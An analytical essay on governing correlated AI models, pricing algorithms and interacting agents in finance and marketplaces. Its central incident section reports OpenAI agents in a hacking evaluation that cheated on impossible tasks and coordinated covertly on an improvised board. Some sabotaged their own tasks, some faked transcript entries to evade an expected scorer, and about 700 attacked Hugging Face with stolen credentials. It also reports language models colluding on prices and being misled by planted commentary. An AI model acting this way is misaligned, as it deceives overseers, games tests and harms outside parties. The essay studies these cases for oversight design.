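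This may soon change in the EU. Portfolio reports that Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, expects AI companies to meet the criteria and says some have asked about joining. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank said everyone in the field expects the list to include an AI company sooner or later. In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended in early 2026 that the Treasury designate AI as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury's first four designations were all cloud and technology companies, but it may add more.

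Designation would help the forty lenders if their model went offline, but it would do much less to prevent errors in valuing houses on flood plains. The British regulators' oversight of designated suppliers covers only the resilience of the services they provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A model that was always available could meet this standard and still overvalue the same houses for all forty lenders.

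The lenders' supervisors can ask each lender about the model, but the lender may not know the answer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that financial regulation assumes a firm knows about and controls the risks it creates, whereas much of the knowledge about an AI system is held by its developer and the companies that adapted it. Some risks arise only when these companies' products interact, so there may be nobody supervisors can ask about them. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also regulate its AI suppliers.

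The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and so make a crisis worse. In October 2025 it reported that supervisors were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and were short of comparable data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much. This is almost exactly the flood-plain problem, but these warnings don't oblige a lender to use a different model.

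### One pricing program, many landlords

The best-known dispute over shared pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their current leases and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them.

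A landlord with twenty empty flats would normally lower her rent, because she can't tell whether the owner of the building opposite will do so first. A program that has both owners' data can advise them both not to lower rents, so their tenants pay as if the owners had agreed on a price, even if the two never speak to each other.

Antitrust liability generally requires an agreement, and firms that use the same software haven't necessarily made one. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same pricing software. The hotel guests who sued did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, or that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

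California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an illegal agreement, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits under California's antitrust law easier to start. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that each firm acted independently, though they still have to prove the agreement later.

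New York's law is stricter but covers only residential rents. It took effect in December 2025 and targets software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such a recommendation breaks the law, even if she has never contacted a competitor. Supplying the software can also be illegal. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that the First Amendment protects advice about rents as speech.

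In the same month, RealPage and the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement, subject to court approval. It bars RealPage from using competing landlords' private data to calculate a recommendation. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The terms do not apply to its competitors.

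| Conduct | California's AB 325 | New York's rent law | RealPage settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords agree to follow one program's rents | Illegal | Illegal | Already illegal under federal law |
| Landlords separately use a program that pools their private current rents | Illegal only with an agreement or coercion | Illegal if knowing or reckless | RealPage may not offer it |
| Landlords separately use a program that compares only public rents | Illegal only with an agreement or coercion | Probably illegal, since the law makes no exception for public data | Allowed |
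| Landlords separately ask the same general chatbot for advice and give it no competitor's data | Probably legal | Probably legal | Not covered |

The last row matters most for AI models in general. If the forty lenders each ask the same chatbot what interest rate to charge, they may get similar answers without sharing any data. A plaintiff could argue that the chatbot "uses competitor data" because it learned competitors' published rates in training, but courts have yet to settle what that phrase covers. In experiments by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, language models acting for simulated competitors set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

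So these laws cover shared data, agreements and pressure, all of which leave evidence such as contracts and emails. They don't cover similar behavior by itself. This limit is sensible for laws that can carry heavy penalties, since two honest competitors with the same costs will often charge the same price.

### Proposals to limit resemblance

The economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, recommend limiting dependence on any single base model before something goes wrong. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. They argue that monitoring can't remove the risk a common model creates, because by the time a supervisor notices some harm, it will already be irreversible. Their argument is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how much dependence is too much.

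Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a ceiling of 0.5 on the correlation between the AI models of systemically important financial institutions, the ones whose failure could bring down others. They call the figure tentative and subject to further evidence.

The proposal comes from a model of a stock market in which AI systems make similar errors, and the resulting trades then affect the data on which those systems are retrained. The strength of this feedback loop is

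r = φρβ / λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how alike their AI systems are, β is how strongly predictions affect what they predict, and λ′ is how much trading moves prices. Losses in a crash grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). If r is 0.25, for example, a loss of 10% becomes about 13%.

Meng and Chen estimate that φ is 0.7, ρ is 0.6 and β is 0.28, which puts r between 0.15 and 0.35 and makes crash losses 18% to 54% larger. If everything else stayed the same, cutting ρ from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce r by a sixth. Losses would then be about 14% to 41% larger, so most of the added loss would remain. In their simulation with 500 institutions, the ceiling also produced only a "modest improvement". Limiting how heavily institutions relied on AI in place of human judgement worked better, reducing volatility by 26%.

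Meng and Chen's inputs are uncertain. They infer the 70% adoption rate from how similar investors' portfolios have become, so the rate isn't independent evidence that AI made the portfolios similar. They acknowledge that their estimate of β may partly reflect investors learning sensibly from prices. Their holdings data are quarterly, but the herding in their theory can happen within minutes.

It is also unclear what a supervisor would measure. In the model, each institution's signal contains a shared error with weight ρ and a private error with weight √(1 − ρ²). If the two kinds of error have equal variance before weighting, the correlation between two institutions' errors is ρ², so a ceiling of 0.5 on ρ allows a measured correlation of at most 0.25. A supervisor who applied the 0.5 ceiling to measured correlation would allow twice as much.

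*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also suggests that institutions report a "model diversity ratio" with their other risk figures, much as they report how concentrated their investments are. The paper doesn't define the ratio, which could mean the number of suppliers, the share of decisions that depend on the largest supplier, or how often different models make the same mistake. The forty lenders could do well on the first measure by using ten suppliers and still all overvalue the same houses.

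They also propose a tax on institutions whose trades are too closely correlated. If the threshold were 0.5 and two funds' orders had a correlation of 0.7, the funds would pay in proportion to the excess of 0.2. A fund that gains a great deal from a popular model could keep using it under a tax, whereas a ceiling might prevent that. Exchanges already record orders, so nobody would have to inspect the models. But two funds that sell a company's shares because it has admitted fraud would also pay, even though their trades make the price more accurate.

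### Seven models and 64 trading decisions

A limit on the number of lenders per supplier would work best if models from different companies made different mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven language models. Each model decided how to trade in 64 invented situations, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers ran every situation five times and averaged the results.

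They then subtracted the part of each decision that the price gap explained. Any sensible trader would buy a share worth $120 for $100, so it is no surprise when two models both do. The researchers call the model's response to everything else its non-corrective component. They compared these components across all 21 pairs of models.

The more capable two models were on general tests, the more closely their remaining decisions matched. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Together, capability and shared provider accounted for 47% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

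Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. The paper's appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company. An effect would have to be very large to show up in three pairs. The 21 pairs also aren't independent. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. In Kim and colleagues' much larger leaderboard data, accuracy was also linked to similarity, but so was having the same developer, so changing supplier probably helps somewhat.

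The correlation also does not necessarily reflect shared mistakes. Ross and colleagues subtracted only the response to the price gap, so two models that both made good use of an analyst's opinion would also count as correlated. They accept that the non-corrective component can include well-reasoned decisions. Weak models may have looked less alike partly because their answers were more random.

### Why more agents help only up to a point

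If many traders each make independent errors, the errors largely cancel out. If the errors are correlated, part of them remains however many traders there are. Ross and colleagues express this with a standard formula for the variance of the average, where variance measures how widely the non-corrective components are spread:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single model, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as agents join, but the total can't fall below the second term, which doesn't depend on N.

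In their data, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so the average correlation was 0.010 / 0.021, or about 0.48. More agents can reduce only the remaining 0.011 of the variance. With ten agents, the variance is 0.011 / 10 + 0.010, or 0.0111.

| Number of agents | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
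| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Ten agents provide about 90% of the possible benefit. After that, the only ways to reduce the variance are to make the models less alike or to make each one steadier.

The same figures show that the effect of the proposed ceiling depends on which quantity it limits. If it limits measured correlation, the seven models already comply at 0.48, and the rule would change nothing even though about half the variance could never cancel out. If it limits Meng and Chen's parameter, measured correlation can be at most 0.25, which the models exceed by a wide margin. Meeting that limit would lower the floor to about 0.005. A regulator would need to choose between the two quantities before setting a number.

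### When everyone reads the same misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were language models, and the rest bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. The models' similarity was useful in this case because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

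The researchers then gave every model eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model. With neutral commentary, all three had traded in the right direction every time.

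This is a warning about shared information more than shared models. Each simulated market contained only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. It might not have, since the same commentary misled all three models. The commentary was also unanimous and included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate, and the experiment didn't test how human traders would respond to it. For the forty lenders, a rule about using different models might achieve little if every model relied on the same out-of-date flood map.

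### Mandates, access and accuracy

Supervisors would first need the authority to act. Overseers of critical suppliers look at resilience, bank supervisors look mainly at one bank at a time, and competition authorities look for agreements between firms. But the Bank of England and its counterparts have a duty to protect the whole financial system, so they could include a model failure shared by many banks in their stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis. Meng and Chen propose such a test, along with extra capital for institutions whose models are too alike. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that British regulators run AI stress tests. These tests would be easier to introduce than a ceiling, because regulators would not have to decide in advance how much correlation is acceptable.

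Supervisors can learn quite a lot about how similar proprietary models are without access to their inner workings, though Meng and Chen worry that measuring similarity in real time would require it. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors already compare banks' internal risk models every year, partly by having banks run the models on the same hypothetical portfolios. They could similarly send all forty lenders the same 500 invented surveyors' reports, including some for houses on flood plains, and compare the valuations. They would still need independent valuations to tell whether matching valuations were accurate.

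Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose ten lenders switch from models with the correlation and variance that Ross and colleagues measured to a more varied set with a correlation of 0.25. By the variance formula, each new model's variance could be up to 63% higher without increasing the variance of the lenders' average. The system as a whole could therefore gain even if every lender used a worse model. But each lender would bear its own larger errors while the benefit went mostly to others, so few would switch voluntarily. A more stable market would also do little for a borrower whose house the new model undervalues.

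A badly designed rule could even make firms more alike. Meng and Chen point out that institutions that must all pass the same tests and follow the same rules will tend to adopt the same strategies. According to them, the FSB has warned that overly prescriptive diversity rules could have this effect by narrowing the choice of permissible algorithms. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive already addresses a version of this danger. When supervisors find that a bank's internal model is an outlier, they may not correct it in a way that establishes preferred methods or causes herd behaviour.

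If a regulator requires each of the forty lenders to keep a second model from a different developer, 36 of them might choose the same one. A failure of the main model would then send nearly all the lenders to the same backup at once. A cap on how many lenders may rely on any one model would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to decide which lenders must use a less accurate model.

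## Identifying and tracing agents that deal with one another, 2025 to 2026

A cap on how many lenders may use one model addresses the risk that lenders separately make the same mistake. If the lenders' agents also bargain with each other, they can cause a loss together. Explaining that loss requires finding out which agents took part, who ran them and what passed between them. But an agent usually has no name that outsiders can look up, and each company keeps its own records.

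In early 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts the dangers into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also from early 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems outside the agents. These systems would link each action to an agent and the person or company behind it, shape how agents deal with each other, and help people detect and undo harm. Chan and colleagues compared them to the encryption that makes online shopping safe, but had no working version to test.

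### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it records | Who holds the record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for the agent, linked to a responsible person or firm | The agent carries the number, and the issuer keeps the link | The other side knows whom to bill, warn or sue |
| Registry | All identifiers, with each agent's owner, software version and status | A public or industry body | Warning everyone whose agent has the same fault, or cancelling an identifier |
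| Shared activity record | Offers, instructions and payments between agents, with times | A marketplace or neutral third party | Reconstructing events that involve several firms |
| Marketplace rules | The terms each firm has accepted, and any breaches | The marketplace | Expelling agents and settling disputes |
| Platform-wide limit | Total spending, price changes or number of messages | The marketplace | Halting all agents before a small problem grows |
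| Joint investigation | Every firm's logs for one incident | Investigators whom all the firms, or the law, let in | Finding a cause that no single firm could see |

A number alone would be easy to copy, so the issuer would also register a pair of keys for the agent, one secret and one public. The agent signs each message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A firm may run thousands of copies of one agent at once, so the identifier needs one part for the design and another for the copy. If an agent creates helpers, the record should also show which agent created each helper and what the helper may do.

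Finance already has similar identification rules. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who owed what to whom, so they introduced a 20-character code for every company that trades in certain markets. Since 2018, EU rules have also required investment firms to identify the algorithm responsible for a trading decision when they report the trade. Regulators can revoke these firms' licences, but most owners of shopping agents have no licence to revoke.

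### Two buyers and a flour mill

Suppose a bakery chain and a café chain each need 100 tonnes of flour. Both send purchasing agents to an online marketplace where a mill is offering 200 tonnes at £400 a tonne. Each agent has instructions to keep its bid 5% above any other buyer's. The bakery's agent bids £400, the café's bids £420, and the bakery's replies with £441. Within a minute, after ten rises in total, the bakery's bid is £652 and the café's is £621. The café's agent then stops because its next bid would exceed its limit, and the mill accepts both bids. Together, the two chains have paid about £47,200 too much, since there was enough flour for both at £400.

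The bakery's log contains its own bids and the higher bids of an unnamed buyer, so its manager concludes that flour is scarce. The café's manager concludes the same from the café's log.

| Question | Either firm's own log | Shared identifiers and record |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the price rise? | Someone kept bidding more | Two agents kept outbidding each other |
| How many buyers were bidding? | Unknown | Two |
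| Who ran the other agent? | Unknown | The other chain |
| Could this happen to other firms? | Unknown | Yes, if their agents have the same instructions |

If the registry also shows that both agents run the same vendor's software, the vendor can change the instructions for all its customers. A platform-wide limit would help sooner. A marketplace that paused bidding whenever a price had risen by 20% would stop these agents after the fourth rise, at £486 and £463. Even if the mill could hold the buyers to those bids, they would lose only about £14,900.

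In a similar case on Amazon in 2011, one bookseller's program set its price for a textbook about flies slightly below a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. The price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. The biologist Michael Eisen could work out both rules by watching the listings for a few days because the prices and sellers' names were public.

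Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, prices in one futures market began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading. But a pause can also stop honest buyers during a real shortage, so a marketplace has to choose the threshold for triggering one carefully.

### Three tiers of interaction

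The number of these instruments a firm can use depends on whose agents its own agents interact with. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents, so it can number them, log their messages and stop them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as the two chains do when they join the flour marketplace. Neither chain can inspect or stop the other's agent, but the marketplace may be able to. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties on the internet and no authority governs them all, so a firm can trust only what it can verify.

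Reid and colleagues call identity, logging and shared records foundational controls because other controls depend on them. A marketplace can't keep an expelled agent out, for example, if it can't recognise the agent when it returns. They also note that agents' identities are transient and that the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't deter agents as it does employees. An identifier therefore has to lead to a person or firm that will still exist after the agent is gone.

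The framework is an aid to analysis, and Reid and colleagues don't recommend particular controls or policies. They consulted companies, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, about what they were using in mid-2026. Few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Agents that served customers mostly had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. But consumers' own agents, such as OpenClaw, had begun to use companies' services.

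Markets where agents trade with one another, such as one for flour, are still mostly hypothetical. Nobody knows what agents will trade or how, which is a reason to avoid an elaborate registry now. But this is a good time to agree on the form of an identifier, because few companies would have to change their systems.

### Penalties for agents

Other researchers want to govern groups of agents through institutions, much as courts and regulators govern people. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger in a group depends on who communicates with whom, how well outsiders can understand the exchanges, and how far the agents' goals drift apart. They suggest measuring, for example, how long an error takes to reach half the agents. If one of a thousand agents has a false flour price and the number that have it doubles every minute, half will have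 it in about nine minutes, so a weekly audit would come far too late to stop it spreading.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph", which sets out who may act, what others can observe, what each action costs and how evidence is kept and reviewed. The aim is to make obeying the rules an agent's most rewarding option. Suppose two mills' agents could gain £100,000 by colluding, and the fine is £300,000. If there is a 20% chance that someone will detect the collusion and trace it to them, the expected fine is £60,000 and collusion pays. Identifiers and shared records would raise that chance. If it rose to 50%, the expected fine would be £150,000, more than the agents could gain.

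Neither paper shows that this works. Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy preliminary and leave validating it to later experiments. Pierucci and colleagues set out a theory, though a companion paper applies it to agents that set prices in a model market. The theory also works only if agents, or the firms that adjust them, respond to a penalty by behaving better, but an agent could hide the evidence instead.

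### About 1,200 agents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents tried to hide evidence in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Many had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents and began to exchange messages on an improvised message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model,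 and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single agent's transcript might include a decision to cheat, an admission that the attack was outside its task, and a wish to help its "peers", but it could not show how the group worked. The table compares the two kinds of evidence. The figures come from Wijk and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from OpenAI's technical report.

| In one agent's transcript | In the records of the group |
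|---|---|
| Another agent gives it an assignment | One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it |
| It wrecks its own task | "Recruiters" had been persuading agents that were running out of budget to try risky experiments for the others' benefit |
| It joins the attack | Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined |
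| It can't solve its task | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved |

The second row shows why group records matter. A reviewer with only that agent's transcript might mistake the wrecked task for an ordinary failure, although other agents had learned something from it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they are cautious about how much the cooperation helped. The agents sometimes conflicted and never found a general way to fool the test's automated scorer.

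That scorer is relevant to the proposals for penalties because the agents expected it to read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI had not set up this check. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, all in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The prospect of a penalty therefore led many agents to consider tampering with the evidence. A penalty might still work if agents couldn't alter the record, so they should not be able to write to the only copy.

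### Names the agents chose

The agents named themselves, often after their tasks. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent, usually the main coordinator. A list of identifiers would have prevented this mistake.

Login records may not be enough to tell agents apart. In May, OpenAI's agents used a shared login to leave each other notes in an internal service, so no one could tell from the login alone which agent had written a note.

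A marketplace that records only the messages sent through its own system could also miss agents that coordinate elsewhere. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and it thinks this training led them to improvise their own channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, became much more common.

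### What the two companies knew

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 logged events from the attack and correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents. The company did not know which model the agents used or who ran them.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert of its own, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and both companies had come across the same account on an outside service. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

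Finding out who was responsible did not settle why the agents had done it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents already thought their tasks had no solution to steal.

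A shared identifier might have put the two companies in touch sooner, but only if the agents had used it. They logged in with credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, so an identity check at login would have returned the names of innocent people. A registry could still have helped by listing an emergency contact for each organisation that runs large numbers of agents. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, which it could have used to start looking for the right contact.

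Someone also has to act on what the records contain. On 27 June, more than a week before the attack began, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. After another incident in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the board existed or mattered.

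OpenAI has since expanded automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company claims the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that judgement in hindsight, and a monitor can look better on an incident its designers have already studied.

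All the attacking agents belonged to one company, which could number, record and stop them. The case therefore supports group-level records inside a company more strongly than it supports a public registry for everyone's agents.

### Who investigates

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, they traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

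The records had faults that a purpose-built system could avoid. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already gained enough access that they could probably have edited it. The investigators thought it unlikely that any edits had changed the evidence much, but they couldn't rule it out.

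There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Bisconti and colleagues had warned that AI supervisors may share the faults of the agents they watch. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. An official investigator would need to choose and test suitable models before an incident.

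The investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which was about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

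Air-crash investigators have the legal power to demand evidence from both the airline and the manufacturer. A similar body for AI could have combined OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. Companies might respond by keeping fewer records, so a law creating such a body would also need to specify which records they must keep. Developers who exchange incident reports can learn from each other, but they can't demand the underlying logs.

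### Who pays for the flour

A complete record may show what happened without settling who is liable. The developer of the model behind the bakery's agent knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bakery uses it. The software vendor wrote the instruction to outbid everyone by 5%. The bakery chose the software and set the spending limit, but may not have known about the instruction. Reed and colleagues call this accountability fragmentation. They would hold the regulated firm responsible, and also each supplier according to what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

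That approach is fair but expensive, since a court would have to examine three companies to settle a dispute over one delivery. It also leaves out the other agent. The bakery's instruction was harmless until its agent dealt with a second agent that had the same instruction. If both agents came from one vendor, that vendor is the obvious one to blame, because it could have tested two copies against each other. If they came from different vendors, neither vendor could have tested the combination without the other's help.

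A simpler rule would bind each user to whatever its agent agrees to. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to adopt, is close to this. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The two chains would have to pay the mill unless the mill should have noticed that something was wrong. A price rise of 63% in a minute might be enough warning, and the marketplace's record would show what information was available to the mill's own system.

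Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether the party that profited had known of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had in mind, because the program could only do what he had written. That test would be much harder to apply to an agent whose choices its owner can't predict.

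*Agents in a Tangled Bank*, a law review article, compares AI agents with other independent actors the law already deals with: people, companies and animals. It argues for rules on whole systems of agents as well as on individual ones. The comparison with animals is useful for liability, because an owner can be liable for a dog that nobody can fully control, and a tag on the dog's collar helps the victim find the owner. But when two dogs fight, a court still has to decide which owner pays, and the same problem arises when two agents push up a price.

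The Hugging Face case is simpler in one respect, because one company, OpenAI, developed the models, set up the test and ran the agents. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete record of what agents buy would reveal a lot about the people and companies they buy for. A family's shopping agent might order a pregnancy test and a book on divorce in the same week. Companies would worry too, since the café chain could learn from the flour record what its competitor pays. Antitrust authorities object when competitors pool current prices through pricing software, and they could also object to a record that every member of a marketplace can read.

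America's stock markets show how these disputes can develop. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators had to combine records from many trading venues and took almost five months to publish a full explanation. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges to build a single record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Critics attacked it as mass surveillance of investors. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting most customers' names, addresses and years of birth, but it kept the record of trades.

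Agent identifiers could work like number plates. Anyone can read a car's plate, but only the registry knows who owns the car, and it releases the name for specific reasons. The firms could also keep their agents' messages themselves. For each exchange, both agents would sign a receipt containing the time and a hash of the message, and the marketplace would keep only the receipt. In a dispute, each firm would produce its messages and anyone could check them against the hashes. A firm that had deleted its messages could not produce them, but the receipts would still prove that they had existed.

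This would protect secrets but make problems slower to detect. The marketplace could not spot a bidding war from hashes, so it would still need to see prices as they changed. It could delete the prices after, say, 90 days unless someone had reported a loss. European data protection law already requires organisations not to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

### Competing standards and unregistered agents

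Companies have started to build identification into payment systems, but their methods differ. In the autumn of 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol. Each helps a shop check that an agent has a customer's permission or comes from a known source. If the bakery's agent uses one system and the café's agent uses another, the marketplace has to support both and match their records. A small marketplace might accept only the most popular system, which would give that system's owner power over who may trade.

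Official work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Neither step set a standard. Singapore and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its intelligence partners also issued guidance on agents in 2026. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance on single agents. In August they still counted agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

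Registration would also miss many agents. Anyone can run one at home, and criminals have good reason not to register theirs. A marketplace could refuse unregistered agents or restrict them, for example by capping their purchases at £100 and requiring payment in advance. But an agent that uses its owner's login can look like a person, as the agents at Hugging Face looked like ordinary users. To exclude such agents, a marketplace might have to make every customer prove their identity, and many people would object to that more than to an occasional rogue buyer.

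### Evidence in another country

Suppose the bakery chain is French, the café chain is British, the marketplace is American and the software vendor keeps its logs in Ireland. If the bakery sues, it may have to ask foreign courts for evidence under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. That can take months, and by then the vendor may have routinely deleted its logs.

Criminal investigators can get evidence across borders faster within most of the EU. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order certain online service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The flour case involves no crime, so the bakery couldn't use this procedure.

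The marketplace could solve most of the problem in advance by contract. It could require every firm that sends an agent to keep its logs for a year and, wherever they are stored, to give the relevant ones to an agreed investigator within three days of a reported loss. It could suspend a firm that refused. No such contract covers the open internet, so a firm that deals with a stranger's agent there should keep its own signed copy of everything the two exchange.

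## Agreements between developers on pace, autumn 2026

Contracts and shared records can govern how agents deal with one another, but they do not address the rivalry between the companies that build the agents' models. A pace agreement is an understanding among developers to slow the development or release of more capable models, or to allow it only under certain conditions. On 12 September 2026 the head of one leading developer publicly called for such an agreement. Three rivals responded the same day, and within a week four customers had sued all four companies.

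### Why neither developer slows down alone

Suppose two developers are each about to train a more capable model. Each can wait until its safety work has caught up or start immediately. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, with the first developer's number first.

| | Second holds back | Second proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

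If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If the second proceeds, the first gets 1 by proceeding and nothing by holding back. Proceeding is better by 1 in both cases, and the second developer faces the same choice. So both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if both developers take the danger seriously.

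A promise to hold back helps only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 1, because a developer gains 1 by breaking it. If the penalty is 2, a developer that proceeds alone gets 2 instead of 4, and one that proceeds alongside its rival gets −1 instead of 1. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other does. But the penalty applies only if someone notices the breach. If inspectors would detect only one secret training run in four, the penalty would have to be greater than 4 to have the same effect.

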